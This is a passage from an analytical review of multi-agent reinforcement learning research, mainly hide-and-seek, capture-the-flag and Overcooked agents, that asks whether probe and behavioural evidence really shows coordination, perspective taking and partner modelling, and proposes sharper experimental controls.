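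Wojciech Czarnecki of DeepMind said in an interview that the agents could adapt to teammates of any skill. But an agent can also play well with many partners by doing the same thing with each, if its habits are useful enough, and the training favoured such habits. According to Lu, DeepMind first trained agents in fixed pairs, but one of the two could become a "freeloader" that sat in a corner and did nothing. Pairing agents at random solved this problem and also meant that an agent could not rely on a particular partner's habits. What it learned about one partner was of no use in the next game unless the two were paired again.

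### The testers who learned the agents' routes

DeepMind also asked two professional games testers to look for weaknesses. They played as a team against a fixed pair of FTW agents, always on the same complex map, which the agents had not seen in training. The testers mapped the agents' preferred routes and talked to each other during play to avoid the agents. After six hours, they won consistently. IEEE Spectrum, an engineering magazine, compared this to winning a well-studied set-piece battle. When the map changed with every game, the testers won only 25% of games and drew 6.3%, even after twelve hours of practice.

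The testers could talk to each other in both experiments, so communication alone doesn't explain why they won in the first experiment. When the maps began to change, they lost their knowledge of the agents' routes. Before that, they had learned to predict the agents from past games, and the agents evidently hadn't found an effective response.

But the testers had an advantage, because they could remember all their earlier games. Six hours is enough for up to 72 five-minute games. The agents' networks no longer changed after training, so the agents could adjust to these opponents only through their hidden state. If that was reset before each game, as is usual, they had five minutes to notice that somebody was avoiding them. Training gave them little incentive to look for this, because no opponent in the population had spent hours studying their routes. The exploit is therefore good evidence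 that the agents didn't adapt to individual opponents over many games. It is weaker evidence about what they knew of an opponent during a game, since an agent could track opponents accurately and still keep to its usual routes.

### Division of labour among hiders

In hide-and-seek, hiders building a shelter often each fetched their own box. Baker and colleagues also counted the boxes that hiders locked during the preparation phase to stop seekers from surfing on them. Teams of two locked 25% more boxes than a single hider, and teams of three locked 36% more. Baker and colleagues conclude that larger teams can divide labour and achieve something a smaller team could not.

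The figures look less impressive per hider. If the number of boxes locked by a single hider is 1, the results are:

| Hiders | Boxes locked by the team | Boxes per hider | Added by the last hider |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 0.63 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 1.36 | 0.45 | 0.11 |

Extra hands alone could produce this increase. Suppose that each hider goes to a random selection of the boxes and takes no account of what the others have done, so that effort is wasted whenever two of them choose the same box. If each hider gets to a share p of the boxes, a team of n hiders locks a share of

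1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each hider locks 73% of the boxes (p = 73%) and ignores its teammates, two hiders lock 27% more boxes than one, and three lock 34% more, very close to what Baker and colleagues found. The 73% figure is chosen to fit, but it cannot be much higher, because the reported increase for three hiders would then require more boxes than there were. With a lower share, hiders who ignored each other would gain even more from an extra player. The count therefore provides no evidence that the hiders coordinated.

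It isn't evidence of poor coordination either. A hider in a larger team may spend its time moving ramps or closing the shelter, work that the count leaves out. Hiders can also avoid duplicating work without attending to each other. If each takes the nearest unlocked box, hiders that start in different places will mostly choose different boxes. Researchers could test whether hiders attend to each other by removing teammates from each hider's observations while leaving them in the game. If the team then locked fewer boxes, the hiders must have been using information about each other.

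One episode from a simpler version of the game, with one fixed room, looks more like deliberate teamwork. Hiders in this version protect themselves by pulling the ramp inside and blocking the doors with boxes. In one recorded game, a hider brought in the ramp while its teammate dragged a box out of a corner and passed it to the first hider. Baker and colleagues call this evidence of sophisticated coordination, but it is a single game that they chose as an illustration. The teammate may have been moving the box towards a door, as it would have done on its own, and the first hider may have taken over whatever box was closest. The evidence would be stronger if hiders left boxes where a teammate was about to arrive, and didn't do so when they played alone.

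The other episode comes from a game in which three hiders protect food from two seekers. The hiders learned to push the seekers into a corner before the seekers could move, and to wall them in with long boxes. Two hiders did the pushing. The third followed at a distance, then quickly fetched a box and closed the trap without blocking its teammates' way out. The two hiders' exit depended on a penalty for staying close to the walls after the preparation phase. When Baker and colleagues removed the penalty, one hider stayed inside the trap with the seekers. The third hider seemed to anticipate that its teammates would need to leave. It may have learned to wait for them, or they may have learned to get out before the box arrived.

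### Riedl's objection and Jaderberg's reply

Mark Riedl, an AI researcher at Georgia Tech, denied that DeepMind's agents were really collaborating. According to The New York Times' *DeepMind Can Now Beat Us at Multiplayer Games, Too* (2019), Riedl argued that they merely respond to what is happening in the game and do not exchange messages as human players would. Their play looks like collaboration because each agent understands the game so well. Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Is Learning Teamwork by Dominating in Multiplayer Video Games* summarises the objection as saying that the agents lack communication and intentional cooperation.

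The point about communication is the weaker of the two. The people in DeepMind's tournaments could not exchange messages either, and it would be odd to conclude that none of them collaborated. Whether the agents cooperate intentionally is harder to settle. Smithsonian magazine also reports that they discovered a bug that gave them a burst of speed when they shot a teammate in the back. An agent can benefit from a teammate this way while treating it as a piece of equipment.

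Max Jaderberg declined to define teamwork but pointed to base camping, which he said "is only possible if it is relying on its teammates". An agent that waits for the flag to reappear does depend on somebody else to bring it home, but an agent following the rule for fetch would depend on its teammate in the same way without having any expectation about what the teammate will do.

Another behaviour that The New York Times describes would support a stronger reply. Agents learned to race to the opponents' base when a teammate was about to capture the flag. They set off before the new flag appeared, so they acted ahead of an event that their teammate would cause. But an agent could do the same by reacting to its screen, which shows when the flag is taken. If it always heads for the opponents' base when the flag is taken and it isn't the carrier, it will often arrive in time.

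### Telling a reaction from a prediction

Changing what an agent observes can show whether it reacts to its teammate. *Emergent Coordination Through Competition* (2019), a successor to *Capture the Flag* in simulated football, replaced the teammate's position in a player's observation with ten alternatives and measured how much the player's choice of action changed. The teammate's position had a growing effect between 5 billion and 20 billion training steps, and a larger effect than either opponent's position. This is direct evidence that the players took their teammates into account. But the network had no memory, so nothing a particular teammate had done earlier could affect the player's choice.

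*From Motor Control to Team Play in Simulated Humanoid Football* (Liu, Lever and colleagues, 2021) reports that better players were also better at predicting what teammates and opponents would do. Since training improves many abilities at once, this correlation doesn't show that predicting others' actions made them play better.

An agent can seem to predict its teammate's next action when it is only recognising what the teammate is already doing. In *Observe, Share, or Predict?*, Szlatincsán, Ziliotto and colleagues (2026) had pairs of agents controlled by language models do household tasks together and asked each agent to predict its partner's next action. A lenient score also accepted the action the partner was already carrying out. When only the next action counted, accuracy at naming the type of action fell by more than a third on average. Letting agents see what their partner was doing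 reduced unnecessary work for all four models tested, while asking for predictions lowered the success rate in 15 of 16 comparisons, so the benefits of coordination came from reacting to the partner. However, these models had not been trained with their partners, and a prediction they had to write down may affect their choices differently from one that forms inside a trained network.

For the FTW agent, the decisive observation would be a difference in behaviour between two teammates who look the same at the moment but are about to do different things. Researchers could programme one teammate to carry the flag home through the left corridor and another to use the right one. After several runs, they would compare

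P(action | current observation, left-corridor teammate)

with

P(action | current observation, right-corridor teammate)

at moments before the carrier reaches the fork, with the positions, flag display and latest reward all matched. An agent that only reacts would behave the same way in both cases. If it went ahead to clear the left corridor for one teammate and the right corridor for the other, it would be using what it had learned about that teammate to predict its next move. The researchers would also have to vary which corridor was shorter and where the opponents were, so that the agent could not choose the right corridor from the map alone.

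## Probing hiders for whether the seeker can see them

OpenAI's transfer tasks had no seeker, so they could not show whether a hider knows when a seeker can see it. Chen, Song and colleagues at Columbia University tested for this the same year in *Visual Hide and Seek* (2019). They trained hiders in a simpler game, then probed them for whether the seeker is in the hider's view and whether the hider is in the seeker's view.

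### One learning hider and a scripted seeker

The game takes place in a simulated square room with obstacles to hide behind. The hider receives an image covering 120 degrees in front of it and can move forwards or backwards, turn left or right, or stand still. It gets a reward of 0.001 for every step it survives, up to 1,000 steps, and loses 1 when the seeker catches it. The seeker doesn't learn. It heads for the hider when the hider is in view, then for the place where it last saw the hider, and if it still can't find the hider, it patrols a fixed series of points. The two always start facing each other, although an obstacle may stand between them.

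Unlike DeepMind's and OpenAI's agents, the hider has no recurrent layer and therefore no memory, so it chooses each action from the current picture alone. Since there is no hidden state to probe, Chen and colleagues probed the activations of the network's middle layers, which they call features.

They trained seven hiders from scratch, each in a different version of the game. In the basic version, the hider moves at 2 units per second and the seeker at 1.5. One variant halves the hider's speed, and another lets it accelerate beyond 2. In a fourth version, the seeker wanders at random until it sees the hider, and a fifth combines this seeker with a new arrangement of obstacles in every game. The last two versions reward the hider directly for staying unseen, adding 0.001 at every step when the seeker can't see it and subtracting 0.001 when the seeker can. One of these two also lets the hider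 accelerate.

For each version, the researchers fitted a logistic regression to both questions, took the correct answers from the game engine, and repeated the test on an untrained network. The scores are plain accuracies, not AUCs:

| Version of the game | Average survival (steps) | "Is the seeker in view?" trained / untrained | "Can the seeker see me?" trained / untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 500 | 91% / 77% | 75% / 64% |
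| Faster hider | 526 | 90% / 73% | 78% / 60% |
| Slower hider | 73 | 84% / 78% | 81% / 69% |
| Unpredictable seeker | 277 | 96% / 78% | 95% / 65% |
| Unpredictable seeker, changing maps | 291 | 96% / 79% | 95% / 71% |
| Reward for staying unseen | 236 | 96% / 78% | 95% / 66% |
| Reward for staying unseen, faster hider | 406 | 78% / 72% | 63% / 60% |

In six of the seven versions, training clearly made the features more informative about whether the seeker could see the hider. The exception is the fast hider with the extra reward, whose gain of three percentage points may be due to chance. Nearly all the published accuracies are multiples of 1/1,200, so the test probably used 1,200 pictures. On a test that size, two equally informative networks would differ by three points or more in about one of every nine comparisons.

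The untrained scores also vary, from 60% to 71% on the second question. Part of this variation may come from the share of cases where the correct answer was "yes", which affects plain accuracy. Chen and colleagues don't report that share, and it probably differs between versions, because hiders that behave differently end up in different situations. The gap between a score of 75% in one version and 95% in another may therefore be partly due to an easier test.

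### Whether weakness makes a hider learn more

Probes predicted whether the seeker could see a hider less accurately from the features of the two longest-surviving hiders than from those of three hiders that survived for less time. The probes were right 78% of the time for the faster hider and 75% for the basic hider, both of which lasted 500 steps or more. They were right about 95% of the time for the three hiders that survived for fewer than 300 steps.

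Chen and colleagues plotted this accuracy against survival time and drew a parabola through the seven points. The curve rises and then falls, and they conclude that moderate weakness is good for learning. In their account, a strong hider can run when the seeker comes close, so it never has to learn much about its surroundings. A very weak hider gets caught before it can learn, while a moderately weak one has to make up for its disadvantage by learning richer features.

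Seven points are very few for this conclusion, because a parabola has three adjustable numbers and will fit almost any seven points to some extent. Based on the published figures, the best-fitting parabola accounts for 39% of the variation in accuracy. It would account for 33% on average if the seven accuracies were randomly assigned to the seven survival times.

The versions that differ only in the hider's speed are a more direct test of the account, and they don't support it. Accuracy was 81% for the slow hider, 75% for the basic one and 78% for the fast one, so it was lowest at the middle speed. The improvement over the untrained networks was 18 points for the fast hider and 11 and 12 points for the other two. The account does fit one comparison, between hiders rewarded for staying unseen, where accuracy was 95% for the one with ordinary speed and 63% for the one that could accelerate.

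The three hiders with the highest scores all moved at ordinary speed. They differed from the basic hider in the seeker's script, the map or the reward. Chen and colleagues suggest that these conditions encouraged the hider to pay more attention to the seeker, which could explain the scores without reference to weakness. When the map and the patrol never change, a hider can learn a route that usually works and seldom needs to check where the seeker is, but no fixed route is safe if the seeker wanders at random.

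To separate the two explanations, researchers could train hiders at ten different speeds, with several training runs for each, and probe them all on the same pictures, then repeat this with the unpredictable seeker. If weakness matters, probe accuracy should peak at some middle speed with both seekers. If unpredictability matters, accuracy should be higher with the unpredictable seeker at every speed.

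### What "knows it is seen" amounts to

*Visual Hide and Seek* (2020), the version published the following year, says in its abstract that the agent has "knowledge of its own visibility to other agents in the scene". But because lines of sight run both ways, whether the seeker is in the hider's view can stand in for whether the seeker can see the hider. It is an even better substitute here because the seeker is scripted to turn towards any hider it sees and chase it.

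The pattern of scores suggests that this substitution explains much of the result. The accuracies on the two questions differ by less than three points in four versions, and by 12 to 16 points in the other three. Chen and colleagues also recorded that the basic hider tends to turn its back and run, so the seeker often sees it without being in the hider's view. The fast hider with the extra reward tends to approach the seeker from behind, which puts the seeker in the hider's view although the seeker can't see the hider. Both hiders were often in situations where the substitute gives the wrong answer, and both scored low on the second question.

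In the version with the unpredictable seeker, the accuracies are 96% and 95%. If the two questions had the same correct answer in 98% of the pictures, a probe could reach 95% on the second question by detecting only whether the seeker was in view. If the answers matched less often, the features must contain something more, most likely the direction the seeker faces. Knowing how often the answers matched in the probed pictures would help distinguish these two cases.

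The low score in the basic game doesn't show that the hider fails to understand the seeker's view, either. Without memory, the hider has almost no information about a seeker behind it. A person shown the same single picture couldn't tell whether the seeker could see the hider. Chen and colleagues attribute many of the hiders' captures to this lack of memory.

On a fixed map, a network could use another shortcut and learn to recognise the appearance of corners that are nearly always out of the seeker's sight. This is unlikely to be the main explanation, because accuracy was also 95% in the version with changing maps, where no corner stayed the same from one game to the next.

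For the two hiders rewarded for staying unseen, the reward at every step depended on whether the seeker could see them, which is what the probe was meant to find. The value function's estimates also depended on how long the hider would stay out of sight. A score of 95% after such training is closer to a result of direct teaching than to a discovery made while playing. The hider facing an unpredictable seeker scored as high without this reward, so it is better evidence that the information can emerge through play.

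The most puzzling result came from the fast hider with the extra reward. It learned to watch the seeker while staying outside the seeker's field of view, which looks more like perspective taking than anything the other hiders did. Yet its features were the least informative about whether the seeker could see it. The network may compute this in later layers than those Chen and colleagues probed. Or the hider may not need this information, because a player that trails a slower opponent at a distance will mostly stay behind it.

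A better test would have to separate the cues. Researchers could start with only pictures that contain the seeker, with the seeker facing the hider in half of them. A probe that succeeds on these pictures can't be relying on the seeker's presence alone. But it could still rely on the seeker's face, which is hard to rule out as long as the question is about the hider itself.

Asking about a third object avoids the problem. Suppose the hider sees a seeker, a box and a screen. In half of the pictures the screen stands between the seeker and the box, and in the other half it stands just beside that line. The seeker and the box stay in the same places and the seeker faces the same way, so the seeker's presence and direction don't reveal the answer to "Can the seeker see the box?" The hider's features would have to reflect how the scene is arranged from the seeker's position. Success would be good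 evidence of perspective taking, especially if an untrained network failed. Failure would be weaker evidence, because a hider that only had to hide itself has little reason to work out what else the seeker can see.

### Cache and its built-in seeker

Weihs and colleagues also probed the agents they had trained on Cache, the object-hiding game, for information about the room and the objects in it, but not about the opponent.

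In one test, the researchers turned the agent on the spot by 90 degrees at a time, and a linear classifier had to tell from the agent's recurrent state whether it had more open floor in front of it than before the turn. The classifier was right 85% of the time. However, it did nearly as well with some networks that had no recurrent memory when it received their features for the last four pictures together. Weihs and colleagues explain that a classifier can estimate the free space in each of the last two pictures and compare the two estimates, so the test requires very little memory.

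The Cache agent's eight-point lead in telling whether an object was inside a container or behind it is more convincing than it looks. An object has to travel further forward to end up behind a container than inside it, so a classifier might succeed just by counting forward movements. The researchers tested this count on its own and added it to several of the competing networks' features, and the Cache agent still did better. The test also used rooms, objects, containers and tables that were not in the classifier's training data.

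In the object permanence test, the classifier predicted whether the hidden object was in a given part of the picture. Guessing would have been right half the time, so the Cache agent's 64% is a modest result.

The hider's knowledge of its opponent comes from the simulated seeker that Weihs and colleagues built into it. After exploring the room, the hider picks ten possible places to stand, five that look promising and five at random. For each place it considers three ways of hiding the object, and for each of these it simulates 50 searches, or 1,500 in all. If μ is the average number of steps the simulated seeker needs when the hider stands in a given place, the hider chooses that place with a probability proportional to

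exp(0.04 μ).

A place that costs the simulated seeker 50 extra steps is thus about seven times as likely to be chosen.

Training gave the simulated seeker a lot of information about how the real one behaves. After each game, the training procedure took it along the real seeker's path. At every step, it had to reproduce the probabilities with which the real seeker chose its actions and predict whether the real seeker could have spotted the object from there. No player could observe those probabilities, and a hider would normally have to infer whether the seeker could spot the object.

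With this module, the agent hid objects about as well as people did in rooms it had trained in. People found 77% of the agent's objects there, compared with 80% of those hidden by other people. In new rooms, they found 90% of the agent's objects.

The Cache hider's built-in simulator provides a different kind of evidence from a probe score. Its designers put in a representation of the seeker's search, so no probe is needed to find it, but researchers can test how accurate it is and how much it helps. The simulator can't show whether reward alone would lead a network to represent what the seeker sees, which is the open question with the Columbia hiders. However, the Cache hider uses the simulation to choose where to hide, so the simulation certainly affects its behavior, whereas information that a probe decodes may have no effect on what an agent does.

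*Visual Perspective Taking for Opponent Behavior Modeling* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2021), which shares three authors with the earlier *Visual Hide and Seek*, explicitly trained a hider to predict the seeker's view. The players were small wheeled robots on a board with three obstacles. One network predicted what the seeker would see up to 25 seconds later if the hider took a certain route, and was trained with the seeker's actual view as the correct answer. A second network used this prediction to predict whether the seeker would catch the hider. In a simulated version of the game, the second network was right in 88% of cases, compared with 77% when the first network predicted the hider's own future view instead. Predicting the opponent's view is therefore useful in hide-and-seek, at least against a seeker that follows a fixed script. That gives agents a reason to learn to do it, but it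 doesn't show that they learn it without being given the seeker's view.

### Other tests of perspective taking

Some researchers have tested whether agents can tell if another player can see an object. The idea comes from experiments by Hare and colleagues, in which a low-ranking chimpanzee competed for food with a dominant one and did better when the dominant one couldn't see some of the food. Labash, Aru and colleagues (2019) turned this into a game on a grid in *Perspective Taking in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*. The learning agent gains 1,000 points for eating food hidden from the dominant agent and loses 1,000 for eating food the dominant agent can see. The dominant agent has no learned policy and only observes.

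The best agents took the food in 93% of the cases where it was safe and left it alone in 99% of the cases where it wasn't. Labash and colleagues also trained linear probes on the raw input and every layer of the network to tell whether the dominant agent could see the food. The probes decoded this reliably in three of the four types of agent, and accuracy rose through the network before falling slightly near the output. The rise over the raw input shows that the network had made this information easier to decode.

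The question is whether the dominant agent sees the food, so the agent can't answer it just by checking whether it sees the dominant agent. But the game has no obstacles, and the dominant agent sees everything in a half-circle in front of it. The agent receives the positions and the direction of the dominant agent's gaze as separate inputs, so it only has to learn whether the food is in front of the dominant agent or behind it. The reward also depends on the probed fact, as it did for two of the Columbia hiders. Labash and colleagues cautiously call their agents' ability "level 0" perspective taking, meaning that the agents behave correctly only after thousands of rounds of the same task, while children and chimpanzees solve such tasks without training.

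They also found that the view that best helped networks learn whether the food was visible differed from the one that best helped agents act on that information. Networks trained only to classify the food as visible or not learned fastest with a map-like view from above. When agents had to walk to the food, those that saw the world from their own position did much better, provided that their movements were also relative to the direction they faced. This resembles the finding at Columbia that the longest-surviving hiders did not have the most informative features.

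Even with chimpanzees, success at getting hidden food has other possible explanations. Karin-D'Arcy and Povinelli (2002), in *Do Chimpanzees Know What Each Other See?*, ran eight experiments to repeat the original result and test other explanations for it. Their chimpanzees also got more of the hidden food. But a rival that eats whatever it can see leaves the hidden food behind, so a chimpanzee will get more of it whether or not it considers the rival's view. The grid game avoids this problem because the dominant agent never eats.

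An agent's performance in unfamiliar situations is a better guide to whether it has learned more than a rule for one task. In *Standoff* (Michelson, Sanyal and colleagues, 2024), a set of tests based on the same competition for food, a small recurrent network without a special module for modelling others became very accurate when its training covered the full variety of tasks, but had trouble generalising when its training was narrower. *The 3D-PC* (2024) found a sharper contrast in networks that judge photograph-like scenes rather than play games. After further training on a basic perspective-taking task, these networks came close to human performance, but they fell back to chance on a control set designed to reveal their strategy, while people did not. A probe of a hider could fail in the same way if researchers tested it on arrangements that break the usual link between seeing and being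 seen.

It is easier to use obstacles to test an observer that is not a player. In *Visual behavior modelling for robotic theory of mind*, a robot always drives to the nearest green circle it can see, and a red box sometimes hides the closest one. A second network watches and must produce a picture of how the scene will end. To predict correctly, it must account for the robot ignoring a circle behind the box, even though the observer can see that circle. The network managed this in some scenes and produced wrong or blurred pictures in others. It was trained on examples of how such scenes end, so it may have learned how a box affects the robot's path without representing what the robot sees.

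*Superposition mechanism as a neural basis for understanding others* describes a way to check whether a network represents another agent's view. Its network learned by predicting what would happen to two agents, each processed in a separate stream. The researchers trained a decoder to reconstruct the network's own view from the first stream, then applied the same decoder to the second. It could produce a picture of the other agent's view. This is stronger evidence than an ordinary probe offers, because the decoder had never trained on the other agent's view. But the network was designed with separate streams, and a hider trained only by reward may not separate information about itself and the seeker so clearly.

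Recent tests of vision-language models separate perspective taking from recognising that another agent is present and which way it faces. *Beyond Recognition* (2025) used 144 scenes with toy figures and found that models could recognise which way a figure faced and still be wrong about what it saw. *SpatialToM* (November 2026) includes a task in which a model follows another agent as it moves and turns, and must identify the object that agent never saw. For any recorded match of hide-and-seek, a game engine could determine which objects the seeker never saw, and a probe could look for that information in the hidden state of a hider with memory.

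## Decoding a partner's goals and abilities

The game engine doesn't record an agent's goals or abilities, so researchers need another source of correct answers for their probes. They can set a partner's abilities in advance, or they can wait until a game ends and label each earlier moment with what the other agent ended up doing.

### Which landmark a partner will cover

Matiisen, Labash and colleagues (2018), in *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?*, labelled moments by their outcome. In their game, three agents move around an open area with three landmarks and have to spread out so that each landmark has an agent next to it. They share a reward of

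r = −(d₁ + d₂ + d₃) − c,

where dᵢ is the distance from landmark i to the nearest agent and c is the number of collisions. Each agent receives its own position and velocity and the relative positions of the landmarks and the other two agents. Its network has two hidden layers and no memory.

Matiisen and colleagues trained the agents for 100,000 episodes, then recorded 4,000 more, each 25 steps long. For each step, they trained a linear decoder to predict from one agent's hidden layer which landmark another agent would be covering at the end of the episode. They tested the decoders on a held-out quarter of the episodes. Using the first hidden layer, the decoders were right 50–70% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. Accuracy was above chance at the first step and improved as the episode went on. It was lower when the decoders used the second hidden layer or the raw observations, and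 close to chance when they used the agent's actions. The researchers conclude that the agents had learned to model each other's intentions.

However, an agent with this network has no memory, and it observes the other agents' positions but not their velocities, so it can't infer a partner's intention from how the partner moves. It can only infer the partner's destination from the current arrangement of agents and landmarks. A partner next to a landmark will probably cover it, so destinations become easier to predict as the agents approach their landmarks, which would explain the rise in accuracy.

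The agent's own destination also helps predict where its partners will go. If it is heading for landmark 1 and all three agents end up at different landmarks, each partner must go to landmark 2 or 3. A decoder given only the agent's own goal would identify a partner's landmark correctly half the time, which is the bottom of the reported range.

The advantage of the hidden layer over the raw observations may not be entirely due to learning either. To tell whether a partner at position p is closer to landmark a or landmark b, one can compare the squared distances:

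|p − a|² − |p − b|² = 2p·(b − a) + |a|² − |b|².

The right-hand side contains products of coordinates, which a weighted sum of the coordinates cannot reproduce. But even a hidden layer with random weights computes many nonlinear functions of its input, and a linear decoder could combine these to approximate the products. The comparison doesn't include an untrained network, so it is unclear how much of the advantage came from training.

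### Agents with favourite landmarks

The standard version of the training method produced agents whose destinations seemed even easier to decode. These agents developed favourite landmarks. In one training run, agent 3 covered landmark 3 in 99% of the episodes in which the team covered all three landmarks, and agents 1 and 2 each covered their own favourite in about 75%. A decoder that always predicted each agent's favourite would have been right in 83% of cases on average, without using the hidden state.

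*When Does Reward Teach State?* corrects for this problem in its own probes. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026) reports a probe's "recovery", defined as

recovery = (accuracy − m) / (1 − m),

where m is the accuracy of always giving the commonest answer. A decoder that is right about agent 3 in 99% of cases has a recovery of zero. With three equally common destinations, accuracies of 50–70% correspond to recoveries of 25–55%.

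Matiisen and colleagues instead removed the preferences by shuffling the order of the agents in every training episode, so an agent could no longer assume a certain partner would go to a certain landmark. The 50–70% accuracies come from agents trained this way.

To test whether the unshuffled agents could adjust to their partners, the researchers teamed each one with two programmed agents that went straight to fixed landmarks, leaving one landmark free. The table shows how often each agent covered each landmark with its training partners, and how often its team with the programmed agents covered all three when that landmark was left free.

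| Agent | Landmark 1: usual share / success | Landmark 2: usual share / success | Landmark 3: usual share / success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74% / 65% | 25% / 42% | 1% / 3% |
| 2 | 25% / 28% | 75% / 75% | 0% / 2% |
| 3 | 1% / 5% | 0% / 2% | 99% / 78% |

Agent 3 and its training partners covered all three landmarks in 48% of episodes. Agent 3 succeeded much more often than that when its favourite landmark was free, and almost always failed when it wasn't. By the end of an episode it could see which landmark was unoccupied, so it didn't need to infer its partners' intentions to succeed. The unshuffled agents had evidently learned a fixed division of the landmarks. The shuffled agents did about equally well with trained and programmed partners.

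### Cooks with different speeds

In *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025) chose how the partners differ. Their agents play Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a small kitchen and earn reward for delivering soup. The two subtasks are putting ingredients in the pot and serving. The learning agent has a recurrent layer of 128 units and no training goal that concerns its partner. The partner was trained in advance to do both subtasks and no longer learns. It has a waiting time for each subtask, which is the number of steps between one action and the next.

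The learning agent's waiting time is always 2, and it has an extra action that determines which subtask the partner works on. It can therefore deliver more soup if it finds out what its partner is good at. The partner's waiting times came separately for each subtask from {1, 2, 3, 4, 7, 9} in training and from {0, 2, 3, 8, 10} in testing.

Agents trained with varied partners delivered more soup than agents without memory or recurrent agents trained with only one partner. They were also better at keeping each partner on the subtask that partner was faster at.

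Mon-Williams and colleagues then trained linear probes to predict the partner's speed at each subtask from the agent's hidden states. For each of 46 partners in each of five kitchens, they used 16 games to train the probe and 4 to test it. At the start of a game, the probes did no better than a probe trained on random numbers, but their accuracy rose as the agent saw more of its partner. The study plots accuracy without listing figures, but the curves are clearly highest for agents that had trained with varied partners, lower for those that had trained with a single partner, and lowest for a third kind, which had met varied partners but could not choose their subtask.

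These comparisons support a claim about partners that DeepMind's capture-the-flag probes could not. The FTW agent could learn from its screen or its latest reward that its teammate had the flag, but a cook can't tell from a single view of the kitchen how fast its partner is. A partner that is standing still may be slow, or it may be about to act. The low accuracy at the start is also informative, because the partner's speed didn't depend on anything else in the game. A probe that succeeded before the partner had done anything would have been relying on some flaw in the experiment. The three recurrent cooks also make a cleaner comparison than the FTW agent and the self-play agent, which differed in several ways at once. The cooks had the same kind of network and differed mainly in the variety of their partners or in their influence over them.

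The rise in accuracy during a game is weaker evidence, because each probe received the average of all hidden states up to that point. Suppose a network has no memory, but one of its units has an activation of 1 when the partner acts and 0 otherwise. Over 100 steps, the unit's average would be 0.5 for a partner that acts every second step and 0.1 for one that acts every tenth. The researchers' averaging would measure the partner's speed, even though the network stored no count of the partner's actions. This may be why accuracy rose for all three kinds of agent, including the one that had trained with only one partner. A probe of the hidden state at a single late step would show what the agent itself had accumulated.

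The order of the three agents is also puzzling. Mon-Williams and colleagues argue that accuracy was low for agents without influence because knowing a partner's speeds is of little use to an agent that cannot assign the work. But an agent that always has the same partner doesn't need to learn how partners differ either, and its hidden states were more informative.

A difference in the games may be part of the reason. An agent with influence tends to keep its partner on the subtask the partner does faster, so a probe can predict that subtask by detecting which one the agent has assigned. The partner of an agent without influence changed subtask halfway through, regardless of its speeds. To separate the agent's estimate of its partner's speeds from its assignment, researchers could compare partners that are faster at the same subtask. For example, two partners could both wait one step when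 handling ingredients, while one waits three steps when serving and the other waits nine. If a probe could still tell them apart, the agent would have to encode more than which subtask to assign.

A linear probe might also miss speeds that an agent stores in a more complicated form. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* checked for this by repeating its probes for an opponent's type with a small nonlinear network. Using only linear probes did not fully account for the drop in accuracy it had found between conditions. The same check would be easy to run on the cooks.

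### Changing partners and blind cooks

Mon-Williams and colleagues also tested whether an agent can adjust when its partner changes during a game. In half of the training games, a new partner took over at a random point between 30% and 70% of the way through. In the 600-step tests, the change always came at step 300, and the new partner had the opposite strengths and weaknesses. If the old partner was fast with ingredients and slow at serving, the new one was slow with ingredients and fast at serving.

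In all three kitchens tested, the rate of soup delivery recovered after the change at step 300. The agents had their partners work mostly on ingredients before the change and mostly on serving afterwards. On a two-dimensional map similar to DeepMind's t-SNE plots, the agents' hidden states also moved from the region typical of partners that are fast with ingredients to the one typical of partners that are fast at serving.

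This shows that the agents adapt, but they could do so by following a simple rule of moving the partner to the other subtask whenever soup is coming out more slowly than usual. Because the new partner's strengths were always the reverse of the old one's, this rule would always have been right. It requires some memory of recent deliveries but no estimate of the partner's speed at either subtask. A new partner that was slow at both would be a better test. An agent following the rule would keep moving the partner back and forth, while one that had learned both speeds would settle on an assignment.

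In another experiment, the agents were "blind". They received only their own position, the direction they faced and what they were holding, so they could not see their partner or the pot. The partners only prepared ingredients, and the researchers varied their skill by replacing some of their actions with random ones. The test partners acted at random 0%, 5%, 10%, 90%, 95% or 100% of the time.

| Blind agent | Soups per game |
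|---|---|
| Recurrent, trained with varied partners | 9.43 |
| Recurrent, trained with one partner | 5.8 |
| Without memory, trained with varied partners | 1.08 |

The lowest figure is weak evidence about partners, because a cook that sees only its own square and has no memory cannot track whether it has just filled the pot, and would do badly with any partner. The gap between 9.43 and 5.8 is more relevant, because both agents have memory and the same limited view. Mon-Williams and colleagues take it as a sign that the blind agents had developed an internal model of their partners' abilities. But they report no probe for these agents, and training with many partners may instead have taught them a cautious routine that works with everyone, such as always adding some onions themselves. Adding more onions with a bad partner than with a good one would be evidence that the agents distinguish between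 them.

The learning agent's own speed also mattered. When Mon-Williams and colleagues made it faster, it learned to play in a way that didn't depend on its partner, and when they made it slower, it struggled to learn to play well. Partner modelling emerged only when the agent was fast enough to learn to cook but still needed its partner's help.

### Conventions instead of inference

Agents that learn together often don't need to infer anything about each other, because they can settle on a convention. *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* (Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues, 2025) argues that this explains much of the success of cooperative agents. The paper demonstrates this with a game in which four agents stand in a ring, and each sees what its two neighbours did on the previous step. At every step, each agent chooses an action and predicts the actions of the other three.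 The agents share a reward that depends on how many predictions are correct.

In this game, agents that received no observations, not even of their own past actions, did almost as well as those that could see. Agents can predict each other correctly without observations if, for example, all four always choose action 2 and always predict action 2. Tessera and colleagues also measured the mutual information between the agents' observations and their actions, meaning how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. It was low even for agents that could see, so they had learned largely to ignore their neighbours.

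The researchers then replaced two of the four with programmed agents that followed their own patterns:

| Agents | Score with training partners | Score with two programmed partners | Share of score kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent | 9.97 | 4.80 | 48% |
| Without memory | 9.59 | 4.04 | 42% |
| Recurrent, blind | 8.94 | 4.57 | 51% |
| Without memory, blind | 9.23 | 4.62 | 50% |

A loss of about half is what we would expect from agents that know only their convention. With four actions to choose from, each of the two remaining learners would still predict the other correctly but would be right about each programmed partner only a quarter of the time, so it would get (1 + ¼ + ¼) / 3, or 50%, of its predictions right. The recurrent agents that could see had all the information they needed to notice what their new neighbours were doing, but they kept no more of their score than the blind ones.

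The same kind of network did learn to infer when the researchers trained it with programmed partners from the start. Partner i chose the action

aᵢ(t) = (i + ⌊t / kᵢ⌋ + φᵢ) mod 4,

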